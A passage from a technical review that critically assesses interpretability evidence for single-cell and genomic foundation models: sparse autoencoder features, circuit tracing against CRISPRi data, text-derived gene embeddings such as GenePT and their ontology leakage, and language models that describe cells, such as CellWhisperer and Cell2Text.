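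The atlas paper also finds that the 50 well-labeled features it tested at layer 11 of Geneformer influence the model's predictions. For each feature, Kendiukhov set it to zero, ran the remaining layers and calculated the ratio of the change in output at genes covered by the label to the change at other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and the highest was 114.5.

The ratio is weaker evidence for the labels. Setting a feature to zero directly changes only the positions where it is active, and the label comes from the genes where it is most active. We should therefore expect the effect to be somewhat concentrated on those genes, whatever the feature represents. In scGPT the median ratio was only 0.98. Kendiukhov suspects this is because the original expression values were no longer available, so he had to give every gene the same value.

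### Which genes activate a feature

In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on cell embeddings from scGPT and from scVI, a smaller model that isn't a transformer. They based their feature labels on an intervention. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2025) had earlier characterised each feature by the genes expressed more strongly in cells where it is active, but many such genes merely correlate with the feature.

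Claye and colleagues instead take a cell in which the feature is active and find the most similar cell in which it is zero. They replace the first cell's genes one at a time with their values from the second cell, and record how far the feature falls. If the feature has a value of 5 and drops to 2 when gene X is replaced, X gets a score of 3. A gene Y whose replacement changes nothing gets 0, even if Y is expressed far more strongly in cells where the feature is active. The pathway analysis then uses these scores, averaged over ten cells and three neighbours for each, instead of differences in expression.

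This test identifies genes that activate the feature in the model, which a list of top genes can't do. Like other tests that change one input at a time, it may miss redundant genes. It shows what activates the feature, but not what the feature contributes to a prediction.

An immunologist judged 20 features and 20 individual coordinates from each model without knowing which were which. The features were easier to interpret in both models, but nearly half of them had no interpretation from either the immunologist or the pathway analysis. One reason may be that the average Gene Ontology process has only 3.6 genes among the 1,200 that scGPT received, so an enrichment test has few genes with which to detect an association.

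Individual coordinates are a weak baseline. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* used the same baseline for another model, AIDO.Cell, and found significant Gene Ontology terms for about 64 per cent of the features and 34 per cent of the raw activations. Neither comparison rules out that random directions would do as well as the features. They did in Zhang and colleagues' matched controls in scGPT.

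### Steering features to remove technical effects

Researchers can also steer the model, which means changing a feature's value by hand and letting the model continue its computation. If the feature's direction is d and its value changes by δ, the vector x becomes x + δd. In the toy example, lowering the third feature from 5 to 2 changes (3, 4) to (1.2, 1.6).

Pedrocchi and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to scGPT and scFoundation in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, a preprint from October 2025. They found features for biological and technical signals. By intervening on features, they reduced unwanted technical effects in the models' outputs while preserving the core biological signal. Many features captured cell types across several studies, but these features often did not combine into one general representation of each type.

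The preprint describes the features as "causally related" to the models' behavior. The 2026 conference version, which adds Geneformer, changes this to "functionally related." "Causally related" is defensible for the steering experiments, because changing the features changed the output.

To remove a technical effect, it is enough to show that a feature causes it in the model. A CRISPR experiment is unnecessary because a batch effect is not a property of the living cell. The test is whether removing the feature makes batches mix better while cell types remain distinct. The method can still go wrong if technical and biological differences coincide. If one laboratory sequenced only patients and another only healthy people, a feature that separates the laboratories would also separate patients from healthy people, and removing it would remove both differences.

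### Tracing effects from one feature to another

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, extended ablation to the connections between features. The method, applied to both Geneformer and scGPT, has five steps:

1. Run a cell through the model and record the features at every layer.
2. Set one feature to zero at its layer and use the decoder to compute the altered vector.
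3. Run the later layers from the altered vector and record their features again.
4. Repeat this for 200 cells. For each later feature, divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes, which gives an effect size d.
5. Draw a link if d is above 0.5 or below −0.5 and more than 70 per cent of the cells changed in the same direction as the average.

If a later feature changes by −3, −2 and −1 in three cells, the average is −2, the standard deviation is 1 and d is −2. Changes a thousand times smaller would give the same d, so a large d means that the effect is consistent across cells, not that it is large.

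Kendiukhov found 96,892 links in four combinations of model, input cells and autoencoder. More than half of them came from 120 features of Geneformer in K562 cells. In 80 per cent of those, setting the earlier feature to zero lowered the later one. He calls such links "inhibitory", which is confusing because the earlier feature raises the later one.

Some chains resemble textbook biology. For example, a feature labeled "DNA Damage Response" in Geneformer's first layer supports later features labeled with the transitions between phases of the cell cycle. In K562 cells, 52.4 per cent of the links between labeled features connected two that shared a term, compared with 8.5 per cent when Kendiukhov shuffled the labels. But he had chosen the 120 features for their rich annotation. When he drew features at random from the annotated pool, the share was 21.5 per cent in one draw and 26.3 per cent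 in another.

A follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), avoided this selection by tracing all 4,065 features at layer 5 of Geneformer that were active often enough. Eight of the 20 features with the most links had no label, a share close to the 46 per cent unlabeled in the whole set. Labels are therefore a poor guide to which features matter most to later layers, and studies that examine only labeled features will miss many of the important ones.

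It is less certain how much of each effect comes from the chosen feature. In the published steps, the decoder's output replaces the model's own vector, which would also remove the 15 to 23 per cent of the variation that the Geneformer autoencoders can't reconstruct. Elsewhere the paper argues that this error cancels because both the normal and the altered vectors pass through the decoder, but the first step describes a normal run on the original vectors. A run in which the decoder rebuilds the vector with no feature set to zero would show whether the error contributes, because any links that appeared would be due to it.

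### From 56.4 per cent to almost nothing

Kendiukhov also checked whether the links predict the effects of CRISPRi. He represented each feature by its most strongly activating genes and paired every gene of the earlier feature with every gene of the later one. With 15 genes per feature, one link produces up to 225 gene pairs. If setting the earlier feature to zero lowered the later one, he predicted for every pair that reducing the first gene's expression would reduce the second's.

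In the March 2026 preprint, the predicted direction matched the measured one for 56.4 per cent of 282,250 gene pairs in K562, which Kendiukhov described as marginally better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The size of d was almost unrelated to the size of the measured change (rank correlation 0.038).

The baseline for agreement should be above 50 per cent, because both the predictions and the measurements lean towards decreases. If 85 per cent of predictions and 55 per cent of measured changes were negative, and the two were unrelated, they would agree in 0.85 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.45 = 53.5 per cent of cases. The version published in *Bioinformatics* in June 2026 subtracts this expected agreement.

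| Cells and gene pairs | Number of pairs | Agreement in direction | Expected without any signal | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K562, all | 785,087 | 52.08% | 52.06% | 0.03 |
| RPE1, all | 816,410 | 56.40% | 56.05% | 0.35 |
| K562, with binding evidence | 3,545 | 56.05% | 55.16% | 0.89 |
| RPE1, with binding evidence | 5,009 | 60.27% | 59.24% | 1.03 |

The K562 excess is only about 200 of the 785,087 pairs. The correction accounts for only part of the change from the preprint. The published analysis uses many more pairs, and their agreement in K562 was already down to 52.08 per cent before the correction. The 56.40 per cent in the published table is for RPE1.

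Kendiukhov sees a weak regulatory signal in the last two rows, which cover pairs where ENCODE data show the first gene's protein binding near the second gene, but the evidence for it is thin. If all pairs were independent, an excess of 0.89 percentage points in 3,545 pairs, or about 32 pairs, would be roughly one standard error, and the RPE1 excess would be about one and a half. Pairs that share a perturbed gene are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

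He also found that the pairs of transcription factors and targets joined by the links appear in the ENCODE binding data 2.06 times as often as all possible pairs. But 37.5 per cent of all possible pairs appear in those data, and the comparison includes genes that are silent in K562. Many proteins bind near active genes, so pairs of active genes would probably show some enrichment even without a circuit. Matching the genes by expression would test this.

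### Why a cause in the model may not predict the cell

The links come from interventions, and tracing with 50 or 100 cells gave nearly the same effect sizes as tracing with 200 for the links found in both. Even if all the links are correct about Geneformer, they might not predict the results of a CRISPRi experiment.

Suppose Geneformer has learned that cells expressing DNA repair genes are often dividing, and uses a "DNA repair" feature as evidence for a later "mitosis" feature. This link is only an inference about what kind of cell the model has been given. Setting the repair feature to zero removes the evidence, so the mitosis feature falls. In a living cell, by contrast, turning down a repair gene may leave damage unrepaired, which can stop the cell from dividing, or may have no visible effect because another gene takes over.

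Translating features into genes adds further errors. A feature summarises many genes, so setting it to zero is not the same as turning down any one of them. A single link also gives the same prediction for up to 225 gene pairs, which would be crude even if the two processes were really linked. The near-zero excess is strong evidence against using these links to predict perturbations, but it doesn't show that Geneformer contains no regulatory information.

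In the published paper, Kendiukhov also argues for the links by noting that co-expression explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in their strength, and concludes that they contain structure beyond correlation. That may be so, but random noise would be just as unrelated to co-expression.

In the follow-up study, Kendiukhov steered Geneformer with features that are more active in mature immune cells, multiplying their values by five in immature cells. All three features from the last layer moved the output towards the mature pattern in every cell tested, while most features from earlier layers moved it away. The average shifts were small, at most about 0.003 in cosine similarity. He describes this as causal evidence for control of cell state, but he measured only the model's output. Amplifying random features in the last layer would show whether this shift towards the mature pattern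 is specific to features linked to maturity.

### Interventions in DNA and protein models

Autoencoder features in DNA models are easier to label because genome annotations give the exact positions of many elements. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes autoencoders trained on layer 26 of Evo 2. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports features associated with exon–intron boundaries, transcription factor binding sites and viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. These matches can be precise to a single nucleotide, but they are still associations.

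*Hidden State Genomics* (2026) tested features of DNA language models by intervention. Changing some features, which the paper calls suppressive, could eliminate the predictive signal. Features associated with binding had a gradual effect that grew with the number of other binding signals present. The features fitted local sequence patterns and close molecular interactions better than regulation spread over many elements.

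In proteins, *ProtSAE* (2025) used Gene Ontology terms to guide the training of the autoencoder itself. It tested the resulting features by intervening on seven terms, including "response to bacterium" and "chloroplast stroma", and having the protein model ESM2-15B generate new sequences from the altered vectors. It then predicted the new proteins' structures and measured their similarity to the targeted concept.

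This tests whether a labeled feature changes the output toward what its label describes, which enrichment alone can't do. But another model predicted the structures, and similar structures are only indirect evidence of function. "Chloroplast stroma" is a location that contains proteins of many shapes, so resembling some of them wouldn't show that a new protein would end up there. Showing that would require making the protein and observing it in a plant cell.

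## Gene representations built from written descriptions

GenePT builds gene representations from text, whereas the autoencoder studies use ontology terms to name features that a network has already learned from data. GenePT's developers, Yiqun Chen and James Zou, gave a language model a written summary of each gene and used the resulting vectors in place of those that Geneformer or scGPT learn from millions of cells.

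### From a summary to a cell

The summaries come from NCBI Gene, a US government database with a short paragraph on many genes. GenePT gives a text encoder the gene's symbol followed by this paragraph. The encoder is a language model that converts a whole text into one vector, a list of numbers (1,536 of them with OpenAI's ada-002, the encoder GenePT first used). Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so genes with similar summaries end up close together.

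Chen and Zou represent a cell in two ways. GenePT-w averages the vectors of the cell's genes, weighted by expression. GenePT-s lists the names of the expressed genes from highest to lowest expression, as Cell2Sentence does, and gives the list to the encoder. GenePT-s therefore relies only on what the encoder learned about gene names from its training text and doesn't use the written summaries.

Suppose a cell expresses gene A at level 3 and gene B at level 1, and their summaries have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). GenePT-w gives the cell the vector

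0.75 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 0.2)

If the two levels were swapped, the vector would be (0.7, 0.6). Because the vector is a plain average, a linear classifier's score splits exactly into contributions from the genes. If the classifier multiplies the coordinates by 1 and 2, the first cell scores 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, of which A contributes 0.75 and B contributes 0.55. scGPT's scores can't be split this simply because its attention layers mix the genes. The split would be just as exact with random gene vectors, so it comes from the averaging rather than the text.

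### Results against Geneformer and scGPT

In the lecture slides *Language-guided biology*, Zou (2025) reports a test in which a classifier used two genes' vectors to predict whether the genes share a function. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 with GenePT's vectors and 0.66 with Geneformer's. Zou adds that the text behind GenePT doesn't contain the interactions being predicted. The text can still help the classifier, because two summaries that both mention DNA repair will have similar vectors even if neither names the other gene.

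For cell types, the most useful comparison comes from Palayew, Wang and Bader (2025), in *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models*. They gave each cell the most common label among its ten nearest neighbours in the training data, and found those neighbours using either scGPT's embeddings or an encoded list of gene names. To encode the lists, they tested GenePT's encoder and a smaller open one, Ember-V1.

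| Dataset | ada-002, as in GenePT-s | Ember-V1 | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aorta | 0.872 | 0.906 | 0.960 |
| Artery | 0.916 | 0.924 | 0.949 |
| Bones | 0.353 | 0.427 | 0.326 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.460 | 0.444 | 0.752 |
| Myeloid cells | 0.518 | 0.499 | 0.545 |
| Pancreas | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.784 |
| Tabula Sapiens (many tissues) | 0.682 | 0.703 | 0.690 |

These accuracies are high for encoders not trained on expression data, but neither approach is consistently more accurate. Palayew and colleagues also trained a classifier on both kinds of embedding together, and on most datasets it did at least as well as the better embedding alone, so the text encoder and scGPT seem to capture partly different information.

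### What drives the text-based cell embeddings

To find out whether the encoders use biological knowledge, Palayew and colleagues put a small classifier on top of Ember-V1 and explained its predictions with integrated gradients and with LIME, which repeatedly removes random words from a text and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Both methods explain one cell at a time, so Palayew and colleagues summed the scores over ten cells of each type. In the pancreas data, the ten highest-scoring genes for every cell type included known markers, such as the glucagon gene GCG for alpha cells.

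The classifier on top of the encoder was trained on labeled cells, like the probes in the LRP study, so it would probably rely on GCG even if the encoder treated the gene's name as a meaningless string.

A more direct test replaced each gene's name with a meaningless ten-character code, which was the same in every cell. The table shows the results of this and other alterations on the aorta data. The F1 score is an average over cell types, so rare types count as much as common ones.

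| Input to Ember-V1 | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gene names in order of expression | 0.906 | 0.841 |
| Codes instead of names | 0.830 | 0.605 |
| Names shuffled within the part the encoder can read | 0.856 | 0.681 |
| Codes, also shuffled within that part | 0.615 | 0.216 |
| New random codes for every cell | 0.311 | 0.077 |

The encoder keeps much of its performance when codes replace the gene names. Two cells of the same type express many of the same genes in a similar order, so their lists of codes look alike, and the encoder detects this similarity as it would in two texts that share words. The drop in F1 suggests that names help mainly with rarer cell types. Even this drop may overstate the role of names, because codes probably take up more tokens, leaving room for fewer genes. Even with ordinary names, Ember-V1 can fit only about 152 genes of an average aorta cell in its input.

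Palayew and colleagues also compared the embeddings of individual marker names. In the pancreas data, the top marker for a cell type had an average cosine similarity of 0.644 to other markers of the same type and 0.623 to markers of other types. They count this as further evidence of marker knowledge, but the difference is tiny, and spelling could account for some of it, because genes expressed by the same cells can have similar names, as the collagen genes COL1A1, COL1A2 and COL3A1 do.

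### Whether these models use an ontology

The slides present GenePT as a prior for other models, not as easier to interpret. Dip and colleagues do claim interpretability, crediting GenePT, scELMo and CellLM with "ontology-based interpretability", but none of the three fits that description well.

GenePT's text can contain ontology terms. Zou's sample description of the gene CD24 mentions "protein kinase binding" and "carbohydrate binding", both from the Gene Ontology. The encoder processes these as ordinary words. The Gene Ontology also records that protein kinase binding is a kind of kinase binding, but GenePT doesn't use such relations or attach ontology terms to its output. The survey also describes text-bridge models as aligning molecular embeddings with text, whereas GenePT trains no alignment.

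scELMo replaces the database summaries with text that a language model writes when prompted with the gene's name. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings from language models are good learners for single-cell data analysis*, describe GenePT as a special case of the method. They average the vectors either by dividing by the number of genes or, as in the example with A and B, by the cell's total expression, and can add a vector for a description of the cell itself. The Gene Ontology comes in only afterwards, when they look for pathways among genes that scELMo has selected as possible drug targets. To select them, they set a gene's expression to zero in diseased cells and check whether the cells' average embedding moves towards that of healthy cells. This has the same limitations as in silico deletion in Geneformer.

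CellLM learns from expression data alone, according to the survey's own table. *LitGene*, published in October 2026, trains its gene representations on both text and an ontology, as the survey describes the others doing.

### Summaries written from the Gene Ontology

GenePT is connected to the Gene Ontology through its input text, but this connection doesn't help interpretation. Since 2022, NCBI has filled in for missing curator-written gene summaries with text from the Alliance of Genome Resources, a group of biological databases. The Alliance generates these descriptions automatically from each gene's ontology annotations, using sentences that begin "Involved in" or "Located in". When researchers test GenePT by predicting a gene's ontology annotations, the input may therefore already contain the answers.

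Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When gene summaries reveal the answers*, found generated summaries for 32 per cent of human protein-coding genes. The share was 58 per cent among genes with one to ten linked publications and 6 per cent among those with 101 to 1,000. They encoded GenePT's text with and without these summaries and trained a probe on each version to predict 4,949 ontology terms. The table gives the AUROC for ranking the terms a gene has above those it doesn't.

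| Input | 1–10 publications | 101–1,000 publications | All genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenePT's text | 0.897 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| Generated summaries removed | 0.819 | 0.859 | 0.849 |
| Generated summaries replaced by text from the language model Qwen2.5 | 0.812 | 0.859 | 0.846 |
| Gene symbol only, for every gene | 0.843 | 0.848 | 0.848 |
| Protein sequence model | 0.865 | 0.835 | 0.857 |
| No input, only how common each term is | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.796 |

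The last row shows that a probe can score near 0.8 without any information about the gene. Without the generated summaries, GenePT's text does no better on average than the bare symbol. This comparison somewhat understates the text's value, because removing the summaries leaves the probe to learn from a mixture of full summaries and bare symbols. A more flexible probe lost only 0.033, instead of 0.078, among genes with one to ten publications. The exact sizes of these differences are also provisional, because Wu and colleagues found that their scoring program had mishandled ties, and they no longer have the original predictions to rescore.

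Gene symbols do well because they contain information. For example, names that begin with RPL mostly belong to ribosomal proteins, and an encoder has been trained on text about them. In another test, Wu and colleagues masked the names in a longer text that also included descriptions from the protein database UniProt. For genes with no linked publications, this text scored 0.941 without generated summaries. Masking the names lowered the score to 0.814, below the 0.861 achieved using only the frequency of the terms.

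Deleting every sentence that quotes an ontology term would not remove the overlap between the text and the correct answers. When Wu and colleagues replaced generated summaries with UniProt descriptions, the AUROC for genes with one to ten publications was almost the same (0.905 against 0.909), even though the UniProt text contained the exact wording of only 3 per cent of the terms, compared with about 30 per cent for the generated summaries. But UniProt's curators also assigned 24 per cent of the manual human annotations, so the text and the correct answers often reflect the same people's reading of the same papers.

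The summaries also improved predictions of which genes cells need to survive, which tolerate mutations poorly and which are specific to certain tissues, by about 0.02 each. These labels come from measurements, so the gain can't result from copied ontology terms, and some of what the summaries contribute is useful knowledge. Generated summaries don't explain GenePT's success in predicting shared functions, since removing them changed the AUROC on that benchmark by only 0.005. However, the benchmark's correct answers are based on shared ontology annotations, which curator-written summaries could also reveal.

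### Recent findings and little-studied genes

A stricter test uses annotations that biologists added after the text was written. Wu and colleagues trained probes on annotations from February 2025 and tested them on genes that received their first term from the benchmark's list after that date. For summaries from October 2026, the AUROC was 0.861 with the generated text and 0.800 without it, because the Alliance had by then added the new annotations to the summaries. For GenePT's 2023 text, the corresponding values were 0.789 and 0.798. Protein sequence models, which use no text, scored between 0.855 and 0.868.

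A second test used genes that had no experimental annotations in January 2023 but gained some later. For the 137 of these genes with at most five publications, text from before the cutoff scored 0.877, a plain list of the annotations curators had already inferred for each gene scored 0.889, and a protein sequence model scored 0.917. GenePT's released vectors came close to the protein model, though the text behind them included generated sentences based partly on predictions from protein sequences.

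Having a language model write the descriptions, as scELMo does, removes the copied sentences, but the vectors still depend on published research. For genes with one to ten publications, scELMo's vectors scored 0.037 below the protein model, and they scored higher only for genes with more than 100. This is a serious limitation for a biologist studying an obscure gene. The language model can still write a fluent paragraph about the gene, and a reader couldn't tell from the style how little is known.

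### Reading the vectors

People can read a gene's summary but can't interpret the 1,536 numbers that the encoder makes from it. Duan, Aggarwal and Periwal (2026) start from this objection in *Mapping Gene Expression to an Interpretable Semantic Space*. They note that the dimensions of a text vector have no more direct biological meaning than those of an expression embedding, and that the same is true of a cell's average vector. In the example above, a cell that expressed only a third gene with the vector (0.9, 0.2) would be indistinguishable from the cell that expressed A and B.

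Their method, MESIC, compresses the text vectors of 21,788 genes into 50 components, each with large values for only a small set of genes. They labeled the components much as Kendiukhov labeled sparse features, and found at least one theme for 42 of the 50. When they clustered cells from a lung atlas, the component that best distinguished a cluster rich in airway cells had the label "sperm flagellum". The cilia that sweep mucus out of the airways have the same internal machinery as sperm tails, so the label makes sense to a biologist, but it would mislead most other readers.

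The 42 themes are also less independent than they seem. Duan and colleagues used NCBI summaries from 2026 and removed the source tags, but apparently kept the generated summaries. These contain sentences about ontology terms, so components built from them would be expected to match ontology terms. Uninformative summaries also caused errors when they predicted the type of each gene. They misclassified 47 of 60 genes for one segment of the T cell receptor because those genes had the same summary as genes for another segment, and identical texts produce identical vectors.

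One advantage of text for explanation is that researchers can change the input in meaningful units, for example by deleting a sentence, encoding the rest and measuring how the prediction changes. Wu and colleagues did this for whole classes of sentences. When they scored the probes only on experimentally supported annotations, 92 per cent of the effect of the generated summaries came from sentences that directly state a function or location, and none came from sentences that begin "Predicted to". Because they retrained the probe each time, this shows what the system as a whole learned from the sentences, not why it made a particular prediction.

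### Predicting unseen perturbations

Perturbation experiments avoid most of the circularity, because the correct answers are measured changes in expression. In these experiments, text vectors let a model extrapolate to genes it has never seen disabled, which a model that identifies genes only by number can't do. Suppose disabling a gene with the vector (1, 0) lowers some target by 2, and disabling one with the vector (0, 1) has no effect. A linear regression through these points predicts that disabling a gene with the vector (0.6, 0.8) will lower the target by 1.2.

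Zou's slides report such a test on six datasets, with simple models predicting the effects of perturbations left out of training. Predictions from GenePT's vectors correlated better with the measured results than those from scGPT's on all six datasets, by between 0.01 and 0.07 on five of them. On the sixth, the correlation was 0.79 for GenePT and 0.29 for both scGPT and Geneformer. *GenePert* reports that regularised regression on GenePT's vectors outperformed the leading methods on eight CRISPR datasets. *Scouter predicts transcriptional responses to genetic perturbations with large language model embeddings* describes a neural network that takes as input a control cell's expression profile and the perturbed gene's text vector.

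scGenePT, a 2024 model from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, adds text vectors to scGPT instead of replacing it. According to a news report on vbdata.cn, text alone did worse than expression data, and adding text helped most in experiments that altered two genes at once when the model had seen neither of them in training. Text should help most there, since the model has no perturbation data on either gene. The result also conflicts with the slides, where text alone wins. The two comparisons are quite different, though. Zou tested gene vectors in simple regressions, while scGenePT's developers worked with scGPT as a complete network.

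Benchmarks often can't isolate what text vectors contribute, because the vectors can't predict anything by themselves. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) places GenePT's vectors inside GEARS, an existing network for perturbation prediction, and scELMo's inside a version of GEARS that also learns a second vector for each gene. The scores therefore measure the combination, and a good score for scELMo could have little to do with the text.

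The choice of encoder also affects performance. *GenePT Revisited* kept the rest of GenePT's method fixed and compared encoders on four tasks, including unseen perturbations. Newer encoders improved on ada-002 by 1 to 17 per cent. They may extract more from the descriptions, or they may have memorised more about the genes named there.

One way to test whether a model relies on a gene's description or its name would be to give each gene another gene's description while keeping its own name. If the predictions stayed accurate, they would not depend on the descriptions being correct. If they became less accurate, that would show only that the model uses the text. For example, a summary that mentions ribosomes may lead to a correct prediction because disabling other ribosomal genes had similar effects in the training data, without identifying how those effects arise in the cell.

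## Models that describe cells in words

GenePT and scELMo take text as input and return vectors, which a biologist can't read. CellWhisperer, Cell2Text and Cell2Sentence use language models that can answer in sentences, for example by stating a cell's type, its tissue and its active pathways. They differ mainly in what the language model receives about the cell:

| Model | What the language model receives |
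|---|---|
| CellWhisperer | Eight vectors computed from one embedding of a cell or group of cells and, in the web tool, the names of 50 strongly expressed genes |
| Cell2Text | Up to 4,096 vectors, one for each gene |
| Cell2Sentence | Gene names in order of expression |

Two related models, LangCell and scCello, write no descriptions but use ontologies in training.

### How CellWhisperer matches profiles with text

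In *Multimodal learning enables chat-based exploration of single-cell data*, Schaefer, Peneder and colleagues (2025) trained CellWhisperer on 1,082,413 human gene expression profiles, each paired with a short description. About 705,000 of the profiles come from the Gene Expression Omnibus, a public archive. The other 377,000 are averages over groups of similar cells from CELLxGENE Census, a collection of single-cell datasets. The language model Mixtral wrote the descriptions from the metadata that researchers had submitted with their samples. A typical description identifies a sample as a stage 2 kidney tumour without metastasis, from a male patient.

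Geneformer turns each profile into a vector, and BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, does the same for each description. Small networks then map both vectors into a common space with 2,048 coordinates. Schaefer and colleagues kept Geneformer frozen and trained the rest with a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LangCell*, write this type of loss as

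L = −(1/2T) Σᵢ [log(exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)) + log(exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ))]

where T is the number of pairs in a training batch, sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between profile i and description j, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right description for profile i from the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right profile for description i.

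For example, a batch might have two pairs, with matching similarities of 0.9, other similarities of 0.5, and τ = 0.2. Each fraction is then e^4.5/(e^4.5 + e^2.5) = 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. If all four similarities were equal, each fraction would be 0.5 and the loss would be 0.69.

CellWhisperer's batches contain 512 pairs, so the loss pushes each profile away from the other 511 descriptions. Some of these may describe the sample equally well, for instance when a batch includes two similar kidney tumours. Training therefore rewards any detail that distinguishes samples, including the donor's sex or age.

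### Searching for cells with a free-text query

A user of CellWhisperer might search an atlas for "structural cells with immune functions". BioBERT encodes the query as a vector, and the software takes the dot product of that vector with each cell's stored embedding. If the query vector is (0.6, 0.8), a cell at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and a cell at (1, 0) scores 0.6, so the first cell is the better match. In Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of 24 human organs, the high-scoring cells included fibroblasts, pericytes, and endothelial and epithelial cells, all of which have known or suspected roles in immunity.

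CellWhisperer's score doesn't show which genes made a cell match a query. To find marker genes for developing organs, Schaefer and colleagues searched data from human embryos for terms such as "heart", selected the 3 per cent of cells with the highest scores and ran a standard test for differences in expression between those cells and the rest. The genes they found overlapped strongly with published markers for each of ten organs. These genes distinguish the selected cells from the others, but CellWhisperer may have used different genes to match the cells to the query.

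Schaefer and colleagues also measured how well the scores identify cell types and other properties in datasets that they had left out of training:

| Property | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 20 common cell types in Tabula Sapiens | 0.94 |
| All 177 cell types in Tabula Sapiens | 0.91 |
| Cell types in pancreas data from several studies | 0.89 |
| 229 disease subtypes | 0.82 |
| Tissue of origin in Tabula Sapiens | 0.75 |

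CellWhisperer identified cell types better than CellAssign, which relies on lists of marker genes, and about as well as versions of Geneformer, scGPT and UCE fine-tuned for the task. These are good results for a model with no explicit training in cell typing. Although the datasets were new to CellWhisperer, its training data probably covered most of the cell types, because a million descriptions would mention all the common ones.

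The paper's demonstration on colon tissue is less clear. Cells from uninflamed samples scored higher for "stem cells". Schaefer and colleagues then wrote 400 lines of code for a conventional analysis, which they say gave higher stemness values in inflamed samples. They call the two results consistent, so one of the two directions is presumably a writing error.

### How Cell2Text writes a description

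Kharouiche, Markogiannakis and colleagues (2025), in *Cell2Text*, connect Geneformer to a language model directly:

1. Geneformer, again frozen, produces one vector for each gene in the cell.
2. A small network converts each vector to the format of the language model's own word vectors.
3. The language model, a version of Llama or Gemma, receives these vectors together with an instruction to describe the cell, and generates the text.

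Kharouiche and colleagues trained Cell2Text on cells from a set of one million, which covers 783 cell types and 7,331 donors. Each training description combines the cell's metadata, the Cell Ontology's definition of its type, and the names and functions of its two most active pathways out of 34. They calculated pathway activity from the cell's expression data with existing software, so a biologist could get the correct pathways without Cell2Text.

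To measure accuracy, they extracted the labels from the generated text and compared them with the predictions of two classifiers trained on Geneformer's embeddings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For pathways, an answer counts as correct only if both are right.

| Model | Cell type | Tissue | Disease | Both pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell2Text with Gemma (4 billion parameters) | 77.8 | 73.0 | 77.3 | 42.2 |
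| Cell2Text with Llama (1 billion parameters) | 76.9 | 73.4 | 77.8 | 42.3 |
| Linear classifier | 67.3 | 68.5 | 74.1 | 40.1 |
| Decision-tree classifier | 50.7 | 45.0 | 61.3 | 44.1 |

Kharouiche and colleagues suggest that learning to write descriptions gives the model a richer representation of the cell. But the linear classifier received only one summary vector per cell, while Cell2Text received a vector for every gene and had at least a billion parameters to process them. A large classifier given all the gene vectors might do equally well without producing text. The test cells came from new donors but not from new cell types, so these figures don't show how well Cell2Text would describe an unfamiliar type.

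The generated descriptions scored almost 94 per cent for similarity in meaning to the reference texts. This score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because all the descriptions have the same structure and reuse standard definitions. Comparing each generated text with the reference for a different cell would show how much of the score comes from the shared format.

### Scoring an answer against the Cell Ontology

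Ordinary accuracy treats "T cell" and "neuron" as equally wrong answers for a CD4 T cell. Kharouiche and colleagues therefore also scored answers by their distance from the correct term in the Cell Ontology. They used Personalized PageRank, which imagines a walker moving at random along the links between related cell types. The walker starts at the correct type and keeps jumping back to it, so it spends more time at nearby terms than at distant ones. The similarity between the correct type cᵢ and the answer cⱼ is

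S(cᵢ, cⱼ) ∝ log(1 + PPR(cⱼ|cᵢ)/τ)

where PPR is the share of time that the walker spends at the answer and τ is a constant. Kharouiche and colleagues scale the result so that a correct answer scores 1.

Take a simplified ontology with five terms in a row: CD4 T cell, T cell, lymphocyte, cell and neuron. The correct type is CD4 T cell. At each step, the walker returns there with a probability of one half and otherwise moves to a random neighbouring term. With τ = 1/168, the scores are as follows:

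| Answer | Share of the walker's time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CD4 T cell | 57.7% | 1.00 |
| T cell | 31.0% | 0.87 |
| Lymphocyte | 8.3% | 0.59 |
| Cell | 2.4% | 0.35 |
| Neuron | 0.6% | 0.15 |

Calling the cell a "T cell" costs 0.13, and calling it a neuron costs 0.85.

Distance in an ontology doesn't always reflect how wrong an answer is. In *Cell-ontology guided transcriptome foundation model*, Yuan, Zhan and colleagues (2024) calculated a similar measure for the full Cell Ontology, using whole numbers from 1 to 11, with higher scores for closer cell types. Relative to "T cell", a CD4 T cell scores 6 and a neuron scores 1. But a B cell also scores 6, although no T cell is a B cell. "Hematopoietic cell", a broad category that includes all T cells, scores 1, the same as a neuron. Cell2Text's measure uses the same kind of walk on the same ontology, so it probably has similar problems with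 answers that are vague but true.

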